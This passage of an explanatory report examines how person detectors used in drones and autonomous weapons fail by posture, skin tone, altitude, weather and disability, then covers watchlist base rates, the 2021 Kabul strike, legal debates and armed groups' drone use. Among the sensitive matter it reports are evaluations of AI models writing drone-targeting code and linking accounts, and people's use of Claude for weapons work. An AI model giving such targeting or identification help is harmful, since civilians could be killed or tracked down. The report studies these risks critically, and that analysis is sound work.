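
In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues studied how posture affects detection by running eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side and people whose legs were together, which usually means they were standing still. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. The most accurate detector also had the smallest differences.

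Skin tone seems to matter more when software looks for faces. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of faces in 16,256 images and found that detectors did notably worse on Black people's faces. Leaving Black faces out of the training images widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other group. This is consistent with the street results because clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body, while a face is mostly skin. A drone may therefore work about equally well across skin tones when it looks for whole bodies, but not when it looks for faces.

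### What changes from above

The street studies left out the people who would be hardest for a drone to detect. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues only those above 60. In their survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that many people in one widely used set of aerial images are between 2 and 20 pixels in size. They also list steep viewing angles, motion blur, haze and uneven light as difficulties. One well-known detector scored 50% lower on aerial pictures than on ground pictures, and another scored 30% lower.

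Detectors would probably also do worse on children from the air, though this is an inference. At a distance where an adult of 1.7 m is 20 pixels tall, a child of 1.15 m is about 14 pixels tall and covers less than half the area. An attacking drone gets a better picture as it closes in, but if it chose its target from far away, the better picture helps only if the software checks the target again.

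*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a public military test. Researchers from the Dutch institute TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer and several defence companies ran freely available detectors on unpublished footage from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors did well on people who were large in the picture. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10% on a strict measure. That measure also penalises loosely drawn boxes, so the detectors may have found more than a tenth of the people.

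Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial footage from 17.5% to 27.1% under a looser scoring rule. The same training lowered its score on ground footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that armies still need training images from the setting where they will use a detector. Ukraine has millions of annotated battlefield videos, so its detectors may be much better than these.

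### New places and bad weather

Published scores can also be too high when test images repeat training images. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain-rescue data set were identical to training images. They removed the duplicates and tested the detectors on images of places absent from the training data.

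The researchers set each detector's threshold at one location, aiming for a chosen number of false alarms per picture, and then kept it fixed. At new locations, a standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. An army that sets a threshold on a test range and then sends its drones to another region could face the same problem, even if the software is unchanged.

Venkat and Anjali also describe a real search for a missing woman, in which other researchers ran a detector on 18,759 video frames. The detector had found 84% of people in a benchmark, but in the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

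Bad weather can hide people from a detector without any warning to the operator. For *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), two high-school researchers added simulated flood, fire, storm and night effects to rescue photographs and ran three detectors on them. Some conditions reduced detection far more than others. Almost all the errors were missed people, since the objects the detectors still marked were mostly people. A picture full of undetected people gave the same result as an empty one. Real smoke may affect detectors differently from the simulated effects, but a weapon that relied on such a detector to avoid civilians could treat a smoky street as empty.

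### Heat instead of colour

A thermal camera records heat, so skin colour plays almost no part in its pictures. Air temperature matters instead, as does clothing, which insulates the body and hides its warmth. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) analyses a set of thermal images in which the median temperature difference between a person and the background was only 0.27°C, and nobody differed by as much as 5°C. Detectors could therefore have different error rates for groups that dress differently, but this is untested.

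Thermal tests from the air are also scarce. *FlyPose* (2026) draws on many aerial image collections but lists only one, HIT-UAV, as purely thermal with separate test images. Venkat and Anjali found that HIT-UAV's training and test images appear to come from the same recordings. When they used different recordings for training and testing, a standard detector found 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm every seven frames. They don't break down the results by age or sex.

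### Why "civilian" is not something a camera can detect

Even a detector that never missed anyone could not determine whom it may attack. The five people below show why better pictures solve only part of the problem.

| Person | What the camera may show | What decides whether an attack is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer with a hoe | A figure holding something long and thin | Whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting |
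| Soldier in civilian clothes | An ordinary man | Whether he belongs to the armed forces |
| Wounded soldier | A figure in uniform lying on the ground | Whether he is out of the fight |
| Medic | A figure in uniform, perhaps armed | His medical role, and whether he has acted against the enemy |
| Person in a wheelchair | A seated figure and a metal frame | The same as for anyone else |

Low resolution is part of the reason a farmer's hoe can be mistaken for a rifle. Venkat and Anjali cite imagery from a police search in which each pixel covered 4 cm of ground, which is wider than a hoe handle or a rifle barrel. A sharper camera could distinguish the two, but it couldn't show whether a man with a rifle was guarding his sheep or an army position.

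A soldier in civilian clothes remains a lawful target, although he may lose his right to prisoner-of-war status. A detector trained on uniforms will miss him. If its makers widen the target profile to include men in ordinary clothes, it will also detect the civilians he is hiding among.

In Venkat and Anjali's own drone footage, a standard detector had a walking person among its 16 best candidates in up to 92% of frames, but a person lying or sitting still in earth-coloured clothes in at most 7.5%. Missing a wounded soldier in this way might spare him, but it would also hide him from software meant to count casualties or call off an attack. Software that had been tracking him before he was hit might keep tracking him. A soldier lying down to shoot can also look much like one who has been shot.

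Medics are the clearest example of how correct recognition can lead to an unlawful attack. They wear uniforms and may legally carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a detector for "armed soldier" could match a medic perfectly. The red cross on a medic's armband is supposed to prevent this, but at 4 cm per pixel a cross 10 cm wide covers only two or three pixels, and a thermal camera would usually not show it. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) therefore questions whether a visual emblem is enough when weapons are launched from far away and attack by themselves.

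The same difficulty affects vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and ambulances into a single "vehicle" class and put all people into another. They note that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) warns against "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding the technology and how armies work. The warning is fair for weapons that attack only radars or warships, because they don't target any of these five people. A human pilot with the same blurred picture can't tell a person's legal status either, but the pilot can wait, circle, ask someone on the ground or decide not to attack, while a detector only matches the picture against its classes.

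### People who use wheelchairs or crutches

In 2021 Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, questioned whether weapons run by AI could tell if an assistive device made its user a threat. Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022), one of whom is blind and another a landmine survivor, take up his concern in *The risks of autonomous weapons*. They argue that such weapons would harm people with disabilities disproportionately, because biases in software would add to existing biases in armies and police forces. They also object that states have discussed these weapons for years without consulting people with disabilities.

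The article's evidence about software is indirect. Most of its examples of biased AI concern race and gender, because research on AI bias has largely ignored disability. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots helped pay for the article and cites both it and Quinn in *Targeting people* (2023), so the three sources are not independent.

Direct tests on people with mobility aids have begun to appear. An earlier public set of more than 17,000 images of such people came only from indoor settings such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors to sort the volunteers into nine classes.

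| Class | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | 62.7% | 88.9% |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 51.7% | 66.2% |
| Cane user | 11.2% | 26.5% |

The low scores for cane users came largely from the detectors labelling them as ordinary pedestrians, probably because a cane is so thin. That mistake would be harmless in a weapon's software. The detectors also confused wheelchair users with people using walkers. None of the detectors had a class for weapons, so the test cannot show whether software would mistake a crutch for a rifle. Software trained on rifles but not on crutches could make that mistake.

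The good scores for wheelchair users suggest that training images can solve much of the recognition problem. However, the volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use the aids, and Liu and colleagues filmed them on a single day from poles 4 m high. Real users may move differently, and a drone would film them from much higher. Recognising the aid would also not settle how to treat its user. Someone leaning on two crutches can't easily raise both hands, so a system that treated raised hands as the sign of surrender would not recognise that he was surrendering.

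### What nobody has tested

Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be discriminatory, partly because developers choose the training data and partly because operators may not understand why a system picked a target. It bases this forecast on other AI systems, since nobody has published a test of a fielded weapon's detector on different groups of people.

According to their users and Ukrainian officials, the weapons described so far search mainly for vehicles and equipment, not people. The person-detection results are therefore most relevant to the drones near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described and to future weapons of that kind.

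Outside researchers can do little to fill the gap. The footage that Liezenga and colleagues used is open only to their partners, and public military collections are small. The collection in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) has 1,700 images. An army could run the test on its own detector, at the threshold it uses in combat, but footage from the front probably shows few children and even fewer people in wheelchairs. If the detector correctly labelled all 20 wheelchair users in a test, its true error rate for them could still be as high as 14%.

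## From recognition error to the wrong target

Armies do not publish error rates for their weapons, but assumed rates are enough to show how a recognition error could lead to an attack on the wrong person.

### Fifty names among 100,000 faces

Suppose drones scan the faces of 100,000 people in a town and compare each one with a watchlist of 50 people, all of whom are in the town. The system finds 45 of the 50, or 90%. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also wrongly matches about 100 of the other 99,950 people to somebody on the list. Only 45 of its roughly 145 matches, or 31%, are right. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would still find the 45 people but would wrongly match about 1,000 others, and only 4% of its matches would be right.

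As on the invented road, this is because other people outnumber the targets, here by about 2,000 to one. Even at the lower rate, a commander who attacked every match would hit more than two strangers for each listed person.

Software with a clear view of a face can have an error rate below 0.1%, as Corsight's did on sunny British streets with a much longer list. No public test covers small, blurred faces seen from a drone. A system that picked out fighters by their clothing or behaviour would have less information than one that used faces, so even a 1% error rate might be optimistic.

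Suppose that 20,000 of the town's people belong to a minority, and that the system wrongly matches them ten times as often as everyone else. NIST has measured much larger gaps in some face recognition software. If there are still 100 false matches in all, about 71 are of people in the minority and 29 are of the other 80,000 people. A member of the minority has a one in 280 chance of a false match, and anyone else has a one in 2,800 chance.

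The table below uses invented figures to show the drawbacks of raising the threshold, assuming that the minority's rate stays ten times as high at every setting.

| Threshold | Listed people found (of 50) | False matches, minority (of 20,000) | False matches, others (of 80,000) | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 71 | 29 | 31% |
| Medium | 35 | 7 | 3 | 78% |
| High | 25 | 1 | 0 | 96% |

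Going from low to medium misses ten more listed people and spares 90 strangers, or nine for each additional target missed. Going from medium to high misses another ten and spares only nine strangers. A commander might accept the first change and refuse the second, which would leave ten strangers at risk, seven of them from the minority.

Human review helps, but it cannot make up for inaccurate software. At the low threshold, a reviewer who rejected nine out of ten wrong matches and no right ones would leave 45 right matches and 10 wrong ones, so 82% would be right. If the software's false positive rate were 1%, the same reviewer would leave 45 right matches and 100 wrong ones, so only 31% would be right, the same share as the more accurate software achieved without a reviewer.

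### Wrong matches, wrong lists and persecution

More accurate recognition reduces the harm to strangers whom the system mistakes for someone on the target list. It does not protect people who should never have been on the list, and it makes persecuting a group easier.

Suppose one name in ten on the town's list is wrong, the error rate that officers reported for Lavender. Then five of the 50 people on it should not be there, and the system would find four or five of them. Perfect face recognition would match no strangers, but it would find all five. Only checking the evidence behind each name could protect them. A list can also be unlawful without factual errors. If an army lists everyone who works for the enemy's government, each clerk on the list may really be a clerk, but the law of war still protects them.

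In persecution, the attacker wants to harm people because they belong to a group, so recognition errors can protect them. Suppose 10,000 people in the town belong to an ethnic minority and an armed force wants to kill them all. Software that recognised 60% of them would expose 6,000 people and miss 4,000, while software that recognised 95% would expose 9,500 and miss 500.

Testing for bias would not catch this harm, because software that recognised every group equally well would pass, and it would serve a persecutor better than software that often failed on the minority. Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that for many people, being included in such systems will mean being subject to technology built to watch, criminalise and control them. Adding more of their faces to the training images, the usual remedy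 for unequal errors, may therefore help or endanger them, depending on who uses the software.

### The argument that machines could do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that armed robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Much of his evidence is about how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

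These figures measure abuse and attitudes. They don't show how often soldiers fire at someone they have mistaken for a fighter, the error that better recognition could prevent.

Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better. It does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It feels no fear or anger. It could carry sensors that people lack and combine information from many sources faster. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin cites the belief that this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

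The point about self-protection is sound, but it applies equally to a pilot who flies a drone from another country, so it supports remote control as much as autonomy. A robot will also hold fire in uncertain cases only if its owners set a high confidence threshold, and the table shows how many more targets they would then miss.

Arkin is more careful than many people who borrow his argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states. He lists telling targets from non-targets and recognising the wounded among the unsolved problems, and his own prototype ran only in simulation. He considers an outright ban premature but supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. His main claim is that if robots killed fewer civilians than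 soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them. This is hard to reject without objecting to such weapons on principle, but nobody has published a comparison showing that robots do kill fewer civilians.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

An American drone strike in Kabul shows how badly people can misjudge a target even with time and good cameras. US troops were evacuating people from the city's airport, where a bombing by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians three days earlier. In the 36 hours before the strike, the Americans had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, according to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

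That morning, as many as six drones watched a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. The drones followed it for about eight hours while men got in and out and carried bags. At a compound that housed an aid organisation's office, the men loaded the boot with what the team took to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the parked car about 3 km from the airport.

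The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists them as Zemari Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin and five other children aged two to seven. The team had reported a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car carried a bomb. The investigation later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the second explosion.

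Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. This is close to Arkin's scenario fulfilment, so the case supports Arkin on this point.

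It is less clear that a machine would have spared Ahmadi. His white Corolla had visited the suspect compound, and the drones tracked it correctly all day. A machine whose target profile was "white Corolla seen at this compound" would have matched it. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence and that the failure was probably in linking it to that particular house and car. People made the same kind of error a machine makes when it correctly matches someone to a list that should not have included them.

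The Air Force review found evidence that the children were at the site two minutes before the launch, as Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The strike team had reported only two men. When it reviewed the footage afterwards, it found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Software that marked every moving figure could have given the team a reason to wait. But detectors are worst at finding people who are small or partly hidden, and a screen with no marks might have reassured the team. Used this way, the software could only provide reasons against a strike, and a person would still choose the target.

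Investigators and outside critics also disagreed about how fundamental the problem was. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how teams check for civilians. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls these proposals fairly modest and doubts that honest mistakes made in the moment can explain the errors. If the method was at fault, software that followed the same method would repeat the errors.

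### Context, shared errors and responsibility

Critics of autonomous weapons reply first that a person's status depends on context. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explores this problem. A program might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of a fighter, although civilians in some communities commonly use them. It might mistake a group of men with rifles for an enemy unit when they are hunting or celebrating. At a workshop for the study, experts discussed an imagined loitering munition that would hold its fire if it detected raised arms. Several noted that people in some cultures surrender in other ways and that recorded examples of surrender are rare.

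People misread context too. McKenzie insisted the Kabul strike was not rushed, but also said his forces had no time to study the "pattern of life", meaning what the people they were watching normally did. Eight hours of video could not show that, however fast a computer processed it.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers only in narrow situations in wars between states. Neither position supports using an autonomous weapon to search a town for fighters without uniforms, the situation in which an army would have most use for identity-based targeting.

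Another reply is that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. Bruun and Bo argue that the speed, scale and opacity of these systems are likely to amplify the harm from bias and leave users less time to correct it. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, says that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias. Neither source measures the effect, and the effect does not always make things worse.

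Suppose 1,000 villagers each pass a checkpoint 20 times. Human guards who mistake a villager for a fighter 1% of the time, at random, would misidentify roughly 180 of them at least once. Software that always got the same 1% of villagers wrong would mistake only ten people for fighters. If every mistake led to a death, the software would cause fewer deaths, but those ten people could never pass safely.

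The danger is greater when the mistake involves something that many people share. If an update made the program treat long tools as rifles, every farmer carrying a hoe would be at risk from every drone that received it, all on the same day. Human guards would judge differently from one another, and some might object. Armies can also spread errors, through orders or through habits such as treating men of fighting age as fighters. Software has the advantage that a single correction can fix every copy, but somebody has to learn of the error first, and a drone that flies without a radio link and explodes sends back no data.

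Critics also ask who would be responsible for a wrongful attack. Arkin replies that a robot has no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility for its use. This answers the question in principle, but someone would still have to prove what that human knew.

The Kabul strike shows that human control does not guarantee accountability. McKenzie accepted full responsibility, and investigators interviewed 29 people, but the review found no criminal negligence. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) adds that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day but did not officially recognise the deaths until mid-September. McKenzie said that about six hours after the strike his command had acknowledged possible civilian casualties. Even so, investigators could ask people what they had believed and why.

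Some of the technical experts at SIPRI's workshop thought it impossible to audit machine-learning systems adequately, because nobody can fully explain how they reach their results. The law may partly make up for this. According to SIPRI, commanders can breach the duty to take precautions through negligence, without intending harm, so a lot depends on whether they should have foreseen the bias. An army that had never measured its system's errors by group would find it hard to plead ignorance of such bias after so many public tests of civilian software.

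Some objections do not depend on error rates. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still considers such targeting unethical, because he thinks the principle of distinction rests on more than the number of people who die.

### What the research on bias rests on

Little research deals directly with bias in military AI. Biometric Update's *In a military context, bias in AI reflects the decisions* reports that Ingvild Bode, who studies autonomous weapons, counted Chandler's study among a few notable exceptions.

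In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) suggest that states could define such bias as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on traits such as race, gender and class. They trace it to social inequalities, choices in data processing and software design, and uses the designers did not foresee.

SIPRI's 2025 report examines what such bias would mean under the law of war. Software may mistake civilians for threats or fail to detect them. Failing to detect them matters when a commander relies on software to estimate how many civilians are near a target, because a low count can make a disproportionate attack look acceptable. A count based on pre-war data could easily be wrong. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% during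 a conflict.

The report also discusses the ban on "adverse distinction", which forbids treating people worse because of race, religion, sex or similar traits. The ban clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the choice of targets. If it does, software that systematically overlooked a minority could breach both the ban and the rule of proportionality.

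SIPRI defines bias as unintentional, so its study excludes deliberate persecution. The study draws on earlier literature, five interviews and a two-day workshop where 15 invited experts discussed hypothetical weapons. This is a reasonable way to work out what the law requires, but it cannot show how often a real weapon errs.

Chandler says that she is applying findings about civilian AI to military uses. She argues that a program trained on data from the war in Afghanistan would probably learn to mark men of military age as potential targets, because forces there had used sex and age to help decide who was an acceptable target. She also notes that the public knows nothing about the machine-learning model in the Kargu-2, the drone reported in Libya.

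Many of the civilian systems she describes recognise men better than women, and face recognition tests have found more false matches among women. But in targeting, the greater risk of a wrong label probably falls on men, as it reportedly did when Israeli officers checked only for a man's voice. Civilian tests can therefore show that software makes more errors for some groups than others, but they can't show which group a weapon would harm more, because that depends on the target profile.

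In March 2026, DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, brought together 36 experts. *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) summarises their discussion, which included civilian examples such as bias in face recognition. The experts saw some benefits, such as Ukraine's DELTA system, which records the movements of adult and child civilians separately to help plan aid. But the summary concludes that nobody has yet presented evidence that the safeguards needed for lawful use are possible.

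| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Some face recognition software makes more false matches for some groups | Measurements of civilian systems |
| Officers checked only whether a listed person was a man | Testimony about Lavender, a military decision-support system |
| A weapon trained on data from Afghanistan would mark civilian men as fighters | Chandler's inference from past targeting and civilian AI |
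| Software may fail to detect wheelchair users when counting civilians | SIPRI's hypothetical case |
| Safeguards can reduce bias enough for lawful use | No evidence presented, according to DCAF |
| A fielded weapon makes more errors on some groups than others | No published measurements |

SIPRI proposes that the legal reviews states carry out on new weapons should include tests for unequal results between groups. Such tests could supply the missing measurements if armies published the results. The tests would also need data on the people who live where the army expects to fight, including their faces, dialects and religious customs. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted warned that collecting better data also means more surveillance, and a state that wanted to persecute a minority could use the same records to find its members.

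## Armed groups and the means to target people by identity

A state that wanted to persecute a minority could search its own records to find the minority's members. Armed groups usually start without such records, but several have killed people for their religion or ethnicity, and many now have drones. As far as public evidence shows, people have chosen the targets in all of these groups' drone attacks, either by watching live video or by setting a destination before launch.

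### What armed groups have done with drones

In 2016 and 2017 Iraqi troops fought to retake Mosul from Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that had ruled the city since 2014. IS fighters flew shop-bought quadcopters over the troops to film them and drop small explosives. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, said that on one day about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. People piloted these drones and decided when to drop the explosives.

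The skills have since spread from the Middle East to Africa, according to Finabel (2026), a research centre for European land forces. UN experts reported in 2025 that IS had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its branches in West Africa (cited in Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*).

Their Reuters report also includes unpublished counts from the conflict monitor ACLED. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two homemade bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks. Attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group, and its predecessors bring the total to 235 across four countries.

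An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its fighters in a 30-day course in 2023. The FLA denies that Ukrainians take part in its operations, but CNN reported in September 2026 that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were training its fighters and helping to run operations, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that Kyiv supports illegal armed groups in the region. Ukraine has terminal guidance in thousands of its own drones, so training by Ukrainians is the most obvious route by which the technology could reach an armed group, but nobody has reported that it has. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video in which a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian vehicle in Mali, but they trace the technique to remotely piloted drones and mention no guidance software.

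Hezbollah, the Iran-backed group in Lebanon, uses a different method to avoid jamming. After war with Israel resumed in March 2026, it began flying FPV drones, estimated to cost $300 to $400 each, that are controlled through fibre-optic cable, according to C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026). The pilot can see the target until the last seconds, so Hezbollah needs software less to finish the attack.

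The Houthis, who control northern Yemen, have drones that fly hundreds of kilometres to fixed destinations. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* describes their attack on Abu Dhabi's airport with drones and ballistic missiles on 17 January 2022. They also have Iranian-supplied anti-ship missiles that use an onboard seeker to home in on a ship. A ship at sea is far easier to pick out than a person in a street, so these missiles are weak evidence that the Houthis could build a weapon that recognises people. Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) reports Houthi attempts to power drones with fuel cells, which would increase their range and payload.

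| Group | Reported use of drones | Machine vision or terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Mosul | Filming troops and dropping explosives | Not documented |
| JNIM and the FLA in Mali | Dropping bombs, and diving on vehicles and bases | Not documented, though the FLA has had Ukrainian trainers |
| Hezbollah in Lebanon | Piloted attacks on Israeli troops over fibre-optic cable | Not documented |
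| Houthis in Yemen | Long-range attacks on fixed sites and ships | Seekers on anti-ship missiles, not documented for recognising people |
| Resistance groups in Myanmar | Scouting and attacks on the army | Not documented |
| Rapid Support Forces in Sudan | Attacks with foreign-supplied drones, including on civilians | Not documented |
| Jalisco cartel in Mexico | Dropping explosives on police, soldiers, rivals and villages | Not documented |

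Counts of drone attacks by armed groups cover some regions better than others. In *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks were in the Middle East and North Africa, but they also say that groups elsewhere receive much less attention. A short flight guided by software would be easy to miss in a remote part of Mali or Myanmar, because it could look the same from the ground as a piloted one.

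### Cheaper software, and what is still hard

According to ACLED, drones were rare in Myanmar before the military seized power in 2021, but four years later they were helping to decide battles. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, attributes the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, informal networks that share skills, and improvised production. Similarly, volunteers in garage workshops designed Russia's Molniya drone, which the state later took over. The V2U drone is reportedly guided by a free object detector and a small computer made for robotics students.

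AI models have begun to supply some of the missing expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several models on writing software to steer a simulated drone into a marked vehicle. The best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of simulated flights. Software from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit it in 15%. No model's software could reliably hit a camouflaged vehicle or one surrounded by decoys. Simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in real flight, and Anthropic notes that materials and manufacturing still limit what groups can build.

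In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that a weapons engineering cell in Houthi-controlled Yemen had used its Claude model to support three advanced weapons programmes, according to AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*. Anthropic did not attribute the work to the Houthis themselves. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company also found people using Claude for weapons work in China and Russia, and that the misuse it identified included work on targeting and control systems. The Yemen case shows that the cell saw some benefit in using the model, but not that any resulting weapon worked.

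Anyone who wanted to attack particular people would still need explosives that go off, which JNIM lacked on its first attempt. They would also need skilled crews, and even a drone that finished its attack alone would need someone to prepare it. The drone would have to recognise a person from the air, where faces are small, blurred and often turned away, and no public test has shown how well software can do that.

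An armed group also needs data on the people it wants to target. Israel could score most of Gaza's residents because it had surveillance data on them. Armed groups seldom have anything similar, although they can collect photographs from social media or capture records. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters in Afghanistan had stopped buses and used biometric scanners to find members of the security forces, whom they then killed. This may be the closest an armed group has come to killing people through a watchlist search, and it happened at a roadblock, without a drone.

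AI may reduce the work of compiling a target list more than the work of attacking the people on it. Anthropic gave models invented social media posts and asked them to identify which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained 37,000 words. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it, while one model finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Locating people was harder. When models tried to determine where real users lived from a week of their public posts, the best had a median error of about 20 km. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, too large an area for a small drone to search for one face. But at least one model placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, and some of those people could be in danger from a group willing to look for them.

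### Slaughterbots and the reply to it

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that finds a person by face recognition and kills them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party and students who had shared a political video. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking existing technologies.

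Russell's argument is mainly about how few people an attacker would need. Someone who wants to kill 10,000 people with rifles needs many gunmen, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each weapon finds its own victim, a handful of people could launch them all. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell said that such weapons would therefore become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction. They would leave buildings standing and could spare everyone outside the chosen group, which an attacker might see as an advantage.

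Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the first US directive on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum (2017). He accepted that much of the technology was feasible, but doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that terrorists could get military weapons in such quantities, or that people would fail to defend themselves. He pointed out that something as simple as wire netting would stop the drones in the film.

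Russell and his colleagues published a reply, which Scharre answered in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He acknowledged that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks with drones in the preceding weeks. That January, 13 drones had attacked Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it had stopped all of them. Scharre also wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and institutions as much as engineering.

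Events have favoured Russell's view on production. Ukraine and Russia now mass-produce cheap attack drones, some of which find their own targets. Their makers built them for war against an army, as Scharre would have expected, but the strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station shows that this intended use does little to protect civilians. Scharre also misjudged how terrorists would get such weapons. Armed groups could adapt commercial drones instead of stealing finished weapons from an army, and a friendly state or its citizens might teach them how.

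Scharre has been right so far about the attack itself. Nine years after the film, nobody has documented an armed group sending a drone to find a person by face or ethnicity, and no group in the table is known to have used a drone that picks its own human target. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) states that some loitering munitions can already identify specific people by face without an operator. It describes this as a capability, and adds that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what such systems can do and whether anyone has used them autonomously. The report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, which people often cite as a real case of what the film showed, does not name any victims or mention faces.

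Events have only partly supported his confidence in defences. In Myanmar, jammers and supply problems were crippling the resistance groups' drone fleets by July 2025, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). But jamming works on drones that depend on a radio link, and the drones in the film would not depend on one. Netting would still work against them, but only for people who had put it up before the attack.

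### Attackers who do not mind mistakes

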